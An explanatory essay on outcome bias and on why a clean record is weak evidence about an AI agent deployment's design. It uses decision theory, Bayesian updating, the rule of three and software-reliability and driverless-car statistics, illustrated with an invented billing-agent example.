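# Outcome luck and judging AI agent deployments by short-run results

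## Good decisions, good outcomes and the parts of an agent system

Outcome luck, which philosophers call resultant luck, is the part of a result that the decision maker neither controlled nor could have foreseen. It causes trouble whenever people judge a decision by its result, and companies that deploy AI agents, programs that act on real systems with little supervision, face that kind of judgment early on. A team might run an agent for several weeks without seeing any harm and conclude that it designed the setup well. That may be true, but the team could also have been lucky, given the agent too little work for a rare failure to appear, or not recorded a failure that did occur.

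### Decisions as bets

Decision analysts, who apply probability to practical choices, distinguish good decisions from good outcomes. *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008) describes good outcomes as what people want and good decisions as what they can do to make good outcomes more likely. Outcomes depend partly on factors the decider controls and partly on chance, so a person who always decides well will still sometimes get bad results. McNamee and Celona think rewarding a bad decision that turned out well is as illogical as punishing a good decision that turned out badly.

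The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that every real decision is a bet, and that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome." He called this "a very familiar elementary point" (quoted in Baron and Hershey, 1988, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*). The stakes are easy to leave out. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (National Academies, 2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transportation officials, describes the correct decision for a poker player as the one most likely to win, even if the chance is only 51%. That works when the possible wins and losses are about the same size. A choice with a 99% chance of going well is still a bad bet if the other 1% would ruin the company and a cheap alternative would not.

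Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, coined the term "decision analysis" and used it in a paper he published in 1966, according to Stanford MS&E's *Engineering good decisions*, a memoir by former students and colleagues. In *Πως θα ξέρεις ότι πήρες τη σωστή απόφαση* (Greek for, roughly, "How will you know that you made the right decision"), the journalist Justin Fox recounts a conversation in which Howard said that inferring a good decision from a good outcome is a logical error, though most people do it. Howard's example was an American football coach who tries for two extra points after a touchdown instead of the nearly certain one. When the attempt fails, the commentator calls it a bad decision.

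Poker players call this "resulting", a term that Annie Duke, a retired professional player who had trained as a psychologist, brought to a wider public. In an interview, Nautilus' *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017), Duke describes resulting as tying the quality of a decision too closely to the quality of its outcome. A chess player who loses can be fairly sure of having made a bad move somewhere, but a poker player can play a hand perfectly and still lose. Duke also cites the 2015 Super Bowl, when the Seattle Seahawks, four points down with 26 seconds left and one yard to go, threw a pass that the other side intercepted. The next day's headlines called it the worst play in the game's history. Duke thinks the call was a very good one, and asks what the headlines would have been if a Seahawk had caught the ball.

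Writers disagree about how far to separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. The National Academies cite business writers who consider outcomes irrelevant to decision quality. Duke argues that one car accident reveals little about a driver but fifteen in a year reveal a lot. Fox similarly treats consistently better results as statistics that should inform later decisions. McNamee and Celona make an exception for routine decisions with little uncertainty about the outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be a clue to what the decider knew, so someone who knows only that a space-shuttle accident happened may reasonably suspect bad decisions. Ignoring the outcome seems right for a judge who already has all the information the decider had, because the result then adds nothing about the quality of the choice. Most judges have less information, so for them a result is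 some evidence, and they have to work out how strong it is.

### Four combinations

A decision can be sound or unsound and its result good or bad, which makes four combinations. The statistician Mark Otto names each one in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), a column for members of the American Statistical Association. The failed job application and the uninsured year in the table come from *Decision Chain*, a teaching page by the Decision Education Foundation, a charity that Howard helped to found.

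| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | Deserved win: someone applies for a job well worth having and gets it | Bad beat: the same person applies and does not get it |
| **Unsound decision** | Dumb luck: someone drives for a year without insurance and has no accident and no ticket | Just deserts: the same driver has a crash and pays for it |

Otto observes that people tend to read such a table down its columns, while a decision analyst reads along the rows. Otto worries most about the dumb luck box, because people are rewarded before anyone notices the flaw in the process, and so they do the same thing again. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (2024), from SDG, a consulting firm that Howard also co-founded, gives the example of a driver who has had too many drinks and gets home without hitting anyone. Nobody who knew about the drinks would call that a good decision.

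A deserved win and a lucky one can look identical from the outside, and a good result gives people little reason to look further. Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. The people who made the decision have even less reason to investigate. At a 2019 event covered in Wharton's *How to Learn From Wins and Losses and Other Lessons From Poker*, Duke used the word "resulting" for people justifying their own bad decisions by the good outcomes that followed.

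### Agents, architectures and controls

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It might look up an invoice, change a line in a database, read the database's response, and continue until the task is done. An agent's mistake can be more serious than a wrong sentence from a chatbot, which a reader can ignore, because the agent may already have altered a record or sent money.

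The deployment architecture of an agent system consists of its models, its tools and permissions, the approval steps and monitoring around it, and the means of undoing its mistakes. Two companies can run the same model under different architectures that leave one far more exposed to a given error than the other.

A control is a part of the architecture meant to prevent, catch or limit harm. Most controls have counterparts in offices without AI. Permissions can let an agent read invoices but not delete them. An approval step works like the second signature on a large check: the agent prepares a change and a person releases it. A spending limit, like the cap on a company credit card, doesn't prevent a bad purchase but keeps it small. Logs record what the agent did and when, and they help only if somebody reads them. Rollback restores data to its state before a mistake. It works well for a database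 entry but can't undo an email that a customer has already opened.

When an agent makes an error and no harm follows, the reason may be a control or chance. Suppose an agent enters a credit of $9,000 instead of $90. If a person reviews the entry and rejects it, a control has worked. Now suppose there is no approval step, but the customer happened to close the account the week before, so nobody can spend the credit. The company has had a near miss, an event that could well have caused harm but by chance did not. A report that lists only losses would show zero in both cases.

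### An invented example: the billing agent

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company uses an agent to edit its customers' billing records, for example to correct addresses, move people between price plans or apply credits. The team that runs it considered two designs. Under design A, the agent writes its changes directly into the records. Under design B, a person must approve risky changes first, which costs an average of $5 a task across all tasks, including the many that need no approval. The team launched with design A. In six weeks the agent has done 2,000 tasks with no recorded loss, and the team proposes to keep this design.

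The proposal sounds reasonable. Design B would have cost $10,000 more over those 2,000 tasks, with no benefit visible in the team's figures. Design A may also be the right choice, because paying $5 a task to prevent serious errors is a waste if they are rare enough or cheap enough to fix. But the team wants to treat its clean record as proof of a good design. A clean record is a period of operation in which nobody recorded a failure, whether or not one happened.

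McNamee and Celona's exception for routine decisions probably doesn't apply here, even though the agent does much the same job hundreds of times a week. The approval step exists to guard against rare, expensive mistakes, which may be unpredictable even if the ordinary task is very predictable.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

When the team looks back at its launch, it can make two psychological errors that people often confuse. Suppose that before the launch the manager wrote down a one-in-five chance of a costly billing error in the first six weeks, and none came to light. If the manager now remembers putting the chance at about one in fifty, that is hindsight bias, which means misremembering, or misjudging after the fact, how predictable a result was. If the manager finds the old note and accepts that the chance was one in five, but still rates the decision to launch more highly than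 they would have after a loss, that is outcome bias. It means rating a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even though the rater already knows everything the decider knew.

Baron and Hershey distinguish two ways that knowing a result can affect a judge's verdict. In the first, the result changes the judge's estimate of how likely it was, and the changed estimate then affects the verdict. Baruch Fischhoff had demonstrated this change in estimates in 1975. In the second, the result affects the verdict directly, without changing the estimate. Baron and Hershey tested for this direct effect in experiments that gave people the odds in advance, and found it.

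Otto's column uses a statistical example to show what goes wrong in hindsight. When a series of measurements suddenly jumps to a new level, a forecast that uses only the data available at each date will lag behind for a while, however good the forecasting method. A statistician who later has all the data can fit a curve that passes through the jump. Judging a past decision by what came later is like marking the forecast against that curve.

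A dated note of what the team expected protects fairly well against hindsight bias. It protects much less against outcome bias, because a person who knows the correct odds can still be swayed by the result.

### What the clean record can and cannot settle

The team launched design A six weeks ago based on what it knew then, and nothing that has happened since can make that decision better or worse. Whether to keep design A is a new decision, and the team can legitimately use the six weeks of results as evidence. Baron and Hershey use a deck of cards to explain why. Drawing cards is informative to someone who doesn't know how many in the deck are red, but not to someone who knows it is an ordinary deck and puts each card back. The billing team is drawing from a deck of unknown make-up, and has drawn 2,000 times without seeing a bad card.

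So the team is right to consult its record. The record could still mislead it, for several separate reasons:

- Chance. Design A may be prone enough to failure that six weeks would usually bring a loss, and these six weeks happened not to. Near misses belong here.
- Few trials. Serious failures may be so rare that 2,000 tasks would normally contain none, even with a design that will prove expensive over several years. No special luck is needed for a clean record in that case.
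- Undetected failures. A customer whose bill is $3 too low has little reason to call. "No recorded loss" describes what people noticed and wrote down, and more weeks of operation will not help if nobody is checking.
- Easy tasks. The six weeks may have consisted mostly of address corrections, with none of the bulk price changes that come at the end of the year.
- A cause other than the design. The billing software may reject impossible amounts by itself, for instance, and it would do that under design A, design B or any other.

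## Decision theory on what a result reveals about a design

A board member who has to judge the launch from outside usually doesn't know what the billing team knew at the time, and may have little to go on except six weeks without a recorded loss. Decision theorists have argued both that someone in this position should ignore the result and that they are right to use it.

### The case for ignoring the result

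Arnauld complained in 1662 about people who blame someone for a result that chance spoiled, even though that person acted as wisely as the foreseeable circumstances allowed. Baron and Hershey open their paper with his passage and make the stricter claim that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality, because nobody could have used it to advise the decider. An adviser could have told the billing team to estimate the error rate or add an approval step, but could not have told it which design would turn out to have a quiet six weeks.

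Many criticisms people make after a loss were just as true before it. If the team should have gathered more information about rare errors, it should have done so whether or not a loss followed, and the loss only drew attention to the omission.

Some poker players follow this view as a rule. Otto's column in Amstat News describes a group of strong players who went over difficult hands with Annie Duke. They discussed the cards, the positions and the opponents' habits, but whoever presented a hand had to leave out how it ended.

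Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, applies the same view to the evaluation of people, institutions and AI models. He would accept outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decider has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Six weeks after a launch, a team seldom has that much information about rare failures.

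### The case for using it

This assumes that the judge knows the stakes and odds as the decider saw them. When the judge doesn't, the result is a clue to what the decider knew, as with the space-shuttle accident that Baron and Hershey mention. In a study they discuss, nurses read about a colleague who had left a bed railing down, and some also read that the patient then fell. Knowing about the fall changed the nurses' estimates of how likely it had been. That could be hindsight bias, but it could also be a sensible inference, since a fall suggests that the patient was restless, which the nurse on duty might have known.

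Results are especially useful when the people who made a decision have a motive to mislead whoever is judging it. A team whose bonus depends on the launch can describe its risk estimates too favorably, but it will find a large loss harder to explain away.

In *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), Hershey and Baron asked when it is justified to judge decisions by their results, and objected that research had failed to establish that doing so is a bias. In one such study, *Either a medal or a corporal*, Raanan Lipshitz gave officers in the Israel Defense Forces four versions of a military case. The decision maker either obeyed orders or disobeyed them to do what was appropriate, and either succeeded or failed. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified. By Hershey and Baron's reasoning, that is a mistake only if the officers knew everything the decision maker knew.

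Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that the objection rests on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the error of concluding from a wet street that it rained. The faulty argument is presumably that bad decisions usually turn out badly, this one turned out badly, and so it was probably a bad decision. Lipshitz is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. If bad decisions are rare, a bad result can raise the probability that the decision was bad and still leave that probability low. But Hershey and Baron's defense of using results needs only the weaker claim that the result should change the judge's estimate of that probability.

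### Bayes' rule and the clean record

Bayes' rule gives how far a result should shift a judge's belief about a design. The judge starts with the odds of one hypothesis against another and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The rule is consistent with both views. Suppose someone bets at even money that a die everyone knows is fair will show a six. The bet is bad even if a six comes up, because the judge already knows the odds. Now suppose the bettor may have secretly loaded the die so that it shows a six two times in three. A six is four times as probable with the loaded die as with the fair one, so a judge who sees a six should quadruple the odds that the bettor loaded the die.

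The billing team is uncertain about a failure rate. Suppose design A either has a flaw that makes it fail once in 5,000 tasks, or is sound and fails once in 100,000. The chance of completing 2,000 tasks without a failure is (1 − 1/5,000)^2,000, or about 0.67, if the design is flawed, and about 0.98 if it is sound. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.67, or about 1.46. Someone who began at even odds should, after seeing 2,000 tasks without a failure, think that design A has about a 59% chance of being sound.

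| Result of 2,000 tasks | Probability if A is flawed | Probability if A is sound | Chance that A is sound, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.67 | 0.98 | 59% |
| At least one failure | 0.33 | 0.02 | 6% |

A failure would have been much stronger evidence than the clean record is. At least one failure is nearly 17 times as probable under the flawed design as under the sound one, so seeing one would have cut the chance that the design is sound to about 6%. That is some reason to hold inquiries into disasters and not into successes, but a success doesn't settle whether the design is sound, since the clean record still leaves a 41% chance that it is flawed.

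The updated estimate also depends on the starting one. A skeptic who gave design A a 20% chance of being sound should raise that to only 27%. The calculation assumes that the team notices every failure. If it notices half of them, the ratio falls to 1.21 and a starting estimate of 50% rises to only 55%.

### Paying people for results

Economists arrived at the same ratio while working out how employers should pay. The economist Bengt Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel lecture, considers an employer who cannot see how hard an employee works and sees only a result, produced by effort and luck together. (Economists call the employee "the agent". In the billing example that role belongs to the team, not the software.) The employee dislikes risk, so tying pay to luck has a cost. With two possible levels of effort, high and low, the best contract satisfies

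1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

Here s(x) is the pay for result x, and u′ is the value to the employee of one more dollar at that level of pay. The terms f_H(x) and f_L(x) are the probabilities (strictly, the densities) of the result under high and low effort, and λ and μ are positive constants. When a result is equally likely under both levels of effort, the bracket is zero and the employee gets the basic wage. The employee gets a bonus for results that are more likely under high effort and a penalty for results that are more likely under low effort.

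Holmström finds this form of contract surprising because the employer in the model already knows that the employee will choose high effort. The employer pays by results only to create an incentive. A company could therefore have good reason to give the billing team a bonus for a clean year without treating that year as proof of a good design.

The informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell published separately in 1979, holds that a further signal is worth including in the contract if, and only if, it adds information about what the employee did beyond what the existing signals carry. A noisy signal can meet this condition, and Holmström's example of burglary insurance shows how an accurate one can fail to. If precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes, then once a break-in has happened, the size of the loss reveals nothing more about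 the precautions. The customer should therefore pay a fixed deductible for any break-in, and the insurer should pay the rest, however large.

Baron and Hershey, however, suggest that severe consequences are a clue to severe negligence. Whether this holds depends on the control. In the billing system, an approval step affects whether a wrong credit goes out, while a spending limit affects how large it can be. The size of a loss is therefore good evidence about the spending limit but may be poor evidence about the approval step.

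The principle also allows a judge to use results that the employee didn't influence. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* describes a manager who can affect the share price of one firm but not the prices of others. On Holmström's account, the manager's contract should still include other firms' prices if they help separate the manager's effort from the state of the market. The billing team could make a similar comparison. If other companies run quite different agent designs on the same billing software and also have clean records, the software may partly explain the team's own clean record.

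The theory behind pay for performance also gives a reason to ignore results. Holmström's slides for the lecture list the conditions under which an employer can avoid the trade-off between incentives and risk. One is that the employer can verify what the employee chose. The best contract then pays a fixed wage that doesn't depend on results.

### When a failure is rare and expensive

Suppose each failure costs $2 million, perhaps because the agent applies a wrong price to every customer on a plan. Design A saves $10,000 in approvals over 2,000 tasks. If it is flawed, it still has a two-in-three chance of completing them without a failure, but its expected number of failures is 0.4, so its expected loss is $800,000. If design B fails at the sound rate, its expected loss is $40,000, or $50,000 including approvals. The flawed design looks like the better choice most of the time but costs 16 times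 as much on average.

At these failure rates, the approvals save more money than they cost if a failure costs more than about $26,000. If the agent's worst possible error is reversible and costs $500, the team is right to skip the approvals.

The clean record should change the team's estimate of what comes next, but at $2 million a failure it doesn't change the choice. With a 59% chance that design A is sound, another 2,000 tasks under it have an expected loss of about $350,000, against $50,000 for design B. Design A becomes the cheaper choice only when the odds that it is sound reach 75 to 1. Starting from even odds, the team would need about 22,700 tasks without a failure to get there, which is nearly 16 months at its present pace. A flawed design would on average fail four or five times in that period, so the team would be paying a great deal for the information. (Statisticians can also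 put an upper bound on the failure rate without assuming that it has one of two values.)

Incentives can make this worse, because the $10,000 saved is easy to measure and the risk of a rare failure is not. Holmström warns that strongly rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. The company may need to weaken the reward for savings, even though it can measure them perfectly. BP pushed its exploration arm for measurable results, and Holmström thinks this problem probably contributed to the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A slight delay in repairing a backup system can seem to carry almost no risk.

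### Why the top performer may be the riskiest

Suppose that 100 companies each run 2,000 billing tasks, that 50 use design A, which is flawed, and 50 use design B, and that the companies are ranked from lowest cost to highest. About 34 of the companies with design A have no failure and pay for no approvals, so they rank first, and anyone who copies them adopts the flawed design. About 49 companies with design B come next, each with costs $10,000 higher. The remaining companies, about 16 with design A and one with design B, rank last because each has lost at least $2 million.

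*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) summarizes a model of this effect that the organization theorist James March published in 1991. In the model, firms compete for first place, and each firm's performance varies around its own average. As the number of competitors grows, the average matters less and the amount of variation matters more, until the winner is probably the firm that took the most risk.

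Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu concluded in 2012 that the top performers can be less skilled, on average, than those just below them. In their simulation, as described in Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, each competitor has a level of skill, usually close to the average, and goes through a series of trials in which every success makes the next one more likely. More successes indicate more skill when this feedback is weak, but the relation reverses at the top when it is strong. The highest totals then go to the few moderately skilled competitors, out of many, who start with a run of luck. Highly skilled competitors are rare, and early luck can't help them much because they already succeed most of the time. A second version, with random noise in place of feedback, gave similar results. Liu and Tsay add that the reversal depends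 on the strength of the feedback varying more between competitors than their skill does.

The American pop charts fit the model fairly well. In an analysis of 8,297 acts from 1980 to 2008, those that reached the top 20 saw their next single peak at 40 to 45 on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single.

A study of about 49,000 Swedish men gives weaker support. Liu and Tsay cite it as showing lower average cognitive ability among the highest earners, but Oikofuge describes ability as mostly levelling off above about 600,000 kronor a year, with a slight dip at the very top. Better results often indicate better quality over most of the range. When Liu and Tsay had management and psychology researchers vote on well-known papers, votes and citations were positively correlated in both fields (0.44 and 0.37), although the relation did not hold among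 moderately highly cited papers.

Denrell says this line of research shows that high and sustained performance can indicate risky and inefficient practices. March's version seems to fit the billing agent better, because one correct address change doesn't make the next one easier. Feedback could still matter between projects in the same company. If managers give the deployment with the best early record more reviewers and simpler work, its later record will partly reflect that help. Denrell, Fang and Zhao argue in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance* (2013) that a judge can still draw correct conclusions from a long run of success by allowing for such differences in accumulated advantage.

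### What a company can inspect in an agent system

How much an agent's results should count depends on what else the judge can see. Some parts of an agent system are unusually easy to inspect, and others are unusually hard.

Permissions are easy to check. If someone has confirmed that the billing agent cannot delete invoices, then 2,000 tasks without a deleted invoice add no information. Traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did in each run, are nearly as accessible, and they let the team count errors instead of losses. Suppose that only one serious error in ten leads to a loss, because customers or other software usually happen to stop it. A flawed design A would then make a serious error once in 500 tasks, and a sound one once in 10,000. If the team checks all 2,000 traces and finds no serious error, the likelihood ratio is about 45, which raises the probability that design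 A is sound from 50% to 98%. Looking only at losses over the same six weeks raised it to 59%. Odds of about 45 to 1 are still short of the 75 to 1 that design A would need if each failure cost $2 million.

The model is the hardest part of an agent's design to judge by inspection. An engineer can read an ordinary billing program and find the line that would misplace a decimal point, but nobody can yet read a large language model and predict how often it will enter $9,000 instead of $90 in an unfamiliar kind of task. A trace shows that the agent entered the right amount, but it may not show whether the agent would do so again if the invoice had a different layout. Experiments have to determine how much information a score for the agent's process adds to the final result.

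This opacity strengthens the case for looking at results, though for a somewhat different reason than Baron and Hershey's. Their judge uses the result to infer something the decider knew. With an opaque model, the team didn't know the failure rate either, so the result mostly reveals a fact about the system that was hidden from everyone. That helps in deciding whether to keep design A, but much less in judging whether the team was careful when it launched. Opacity also doesn't make the evidence stronger, since the likelihood ratio for six weeks without a loss is 1.46 whether or not the team has better evidence.

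A company can also study a model's choices without waiting for their consequences. Helzner proposes measuring how closely choices follow expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities. In Helzner's model, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(αη), where η is the option's expected utility and α is the decider's sensitivity to it. At α = 0 the choices are random, and as α grows the decider picks the best option more often. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a decider with α = 10 picks the better one about 73% of the time.

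Helzner used the method to test whether α changed with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The tests covered two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two tasks, insurance claims and gambles on urns of uncertain contents. The data supported an effect in two of the four combinations of model and task. The data were much less informative about the probabilities and values behind the choices, which is a serious gap for the billing team. A model that consistently treated a $9,000 credit as harmless could have a high α and still be dangerous to run without an approval step.

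## Statistics of a record without failures

The comparison between a flawed design A and a sound one depended on two guessed failure rates, one in 5,000 and one in 100,000. A statistician can avoid guessing by calculating how high the failure rate would have to be for a record of 2,000 tasks without a failure to be unlikely.

### The rule of three

Suppose each task fails with probability p, whatever happens in the other tasks. The chance that n tasks in a row all succeed is then (1 − p)^n, and the statistician looks for the p at which that chance falls to 5%:

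(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, fewer than one team in twenty would get through n tasks without a failure. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the shortcut the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons to apply it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero in more than 30 patients.

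For 2,000 clean tasks the bound is 0.15%, or one failure in about 670 tasks. If the company then raises the agent's workload to 50,000 tasks a year, a failure rate of 0.15% would mean 75 failures a year, which the clean record doesn't rule out.

The figure of 75 is a ceiling, and the true number may be far lower. The team also can't conclude that there is a 95% probability that design A fails less than once in 670 tasks, because that would require a starting belief about the failure rate, as in Bayes' rule. Both guessed rates are well below the bound, so the rule of three can't help the team choose between them.

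A record without failures can still settle some decisions. At a failure rate of 0.15%, the highest the bound allows, failures that cost $3,300 each add an expected loss of about $5 a task, which is also what the approvals cost. If failures cost less than $3,300 each, the team is right to skip the approvals. If a failure costs $2 million, the expected loss could be as high as $3,000 a task.

The rule also becomes too pessimistic when people combine several bounds, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises. Suppose the team tracks five kinds of billing error and has seen none of them in 2,000 tasks. Adding the five bounds of 0.15% gives 0.75%, but the bound for an error of any kind is still 0.15%.

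### What the rule assumes

The formula treats the 2,000 tasks as separate trials, which is a strong assumption for software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, explains that a program gives a right or a wrong answer to each input rather than wearing out like a machine part, and that its failures look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. A language model usually adds some randomness of its own. Two tasks with nearly identical inputs may therefore amount to little more than one trial. If the billing tasks came in 40 batches of 50, each from a single spreadsheet, and all the tasks in a batch succeed or fail together, the team has 40 trials and the bound rises to about 7%.

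The failure rate also has to stay the same throughout. If the supplier replaced the model with a new version after 1,500 tasks, only the last 500 tasks are trials of the present agent, and they give a bound of 0.6%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the same difficulty with bug fixes. A fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by it. Becoming confident in a model update seems even harder, since an update can change how the agent handles every task.

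A change rarely makes the whole record useless. After a model update, the team's evidence that the billing software blocks oversized credits still counts, because the billing software hasn't changed. If the team gives the agent a new tool for issuing refunds, its past address corrections are still fairly good evidence of how it will handle new ones, though it might now use the refund tool when it shouldn't. For refunds, as for any new kind of task, the team has no trials, and with n = 0 the record puts no bound on the failure rate.

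Future tasks must also resemble past ones, in their proportions as well as their kinds. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and note that operating systems are much more reliable at some sites than at others. If 1,900 of the billing tasks were address corrections and 100 were credits, the bound for credits alone is 3%. If next year's 50,000 tasks include 10,000 credits, the record is compatible with 300 bad credits.

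The formula is valid only if the team notices every failure. With a detection rate d, the chance of noticing a failure in any one task is dp, so the bound becomes 3/(dn). At a detection rate of one half, it doubles to 0.3%, or 150 failures a year. A rate that low is plausible. About half of all car crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), even though people generally know when they have crashed. If nobody ever notices a certain kind of error, d is zero and the formula gives no bound. The team can estimate d by planting known errors and measuring what share of them people catch.

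The effects of these problems multiply. If the model changed after 1,500 tasks and the team notices half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2%, or 600 failures a year.

### How far testing can go

The rule of three also gives how much testing a target failure rate requires. To show with 95% confidence that the billing agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, the team needs about 300,000 tasks without a failure, which would take six years at 50,000 tasks a year.

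The usual target for civil aircraft is far stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini don't consider it excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it exactly would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

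Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion through Bayes' rule. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program's failure rate (in a particular technical sense), the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing, after a time t₀ without failures, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If nothing else is known about a system that has run without failure, it has a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure must therefore first watch the system run for a billion hours without failure. The billing agent, after 2,000 tasks without failure, would have a 50% chance of completing the next 2,000 without failure and about a 4% chance of completing 50,000.

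One shortcut engineers have tried is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but the returns diminish because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that testers of a command and control system had run it for 22 times its estimated average time between failures by the 40th failure, and for 70 times by the 130th. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs and found that testers would need tens or hundreds of thousands of years to find the last bug that kept each program from meeting the aircraft target.

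Another shortcut is to trust a development method that has worked before. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if nothing is known beforehand about the method's success rate, n successes in n projects give the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, so ten straight successes leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure. A third shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of a program and use the majority output. This helps less than it would if the versions failed independently, because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A company that uses a second AI model to check its billing agent may have the same problem, since both models may well make mistakes on the same invoices.

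Standards bodies have handled this problem differently. The civil aviation standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical targets for software errors because no available method gave trustworthy results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

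Littlewood and Strigini favor designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British guidelines for nuclear plants told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate mechanisms had to provide any further safety. A spending limit outside the billing agent works similarly. If it caps any loss at $1,000, the team can accept a higher failure rate, which it has some hope of measuring.

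Testing is still useful for ordinary targets. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can often measure modest reliability accurately, and Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can run through tests quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, demonstrating the aircraft target takes about 1.3 years.

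AI agents partly fit that exception, because a company can run many copies at once on test data and doesn't have to wait six years for 300,000 tasks. Checking the results is more likely to be the obstacle. Butler and Finelli note that deciding whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it, and at $5 a check, 300,000 results would cost $1.5 million to check. The test tasks would also have to match the real work.

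### The driverless-car record

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND, used the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

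Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers.

Demonstrating reliability takes much less driving when the events are more frequent. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a few million miles could be enough for injuries. The reliability researcher Peter Bishop read their chart as showing that crashes in general require about a million miles. In a mailing-list reply to Bishop, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Thomas (2016) added that the cars must encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

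Driverless cars have since covered the distance. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse. These percentages imply three crashes of the more serious kind, compared with 58 at the human rate. With three failures, the 95% upper bound is about 7.75/n instead of 3/n. That gives Waymo at most 0.03 serious crashes per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles are much better evidence of safety than Google's 1.3 million miles without a death.

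Outside researchers at IIHS compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places, and also found large reductions, of 68% in police-reportable crashes and 81% in injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a 2025 comparison over 56.7 million miles, in which the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

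The record doesn't yet support a conclusion about deaths. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison, and it publishes no separate death rate. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's estimate, but that estimate assumed no deaths and used a national death rate that includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

Waymo's record also provides little information about its competitors. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage. Even for Waymo, researchers sometimes have to estimate mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless mileage in four cities at about 116 million for the period studied. Raising that estimate from 100 million to 130 million lowers the crash rate from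 6.3 to 4.8 per million miles.

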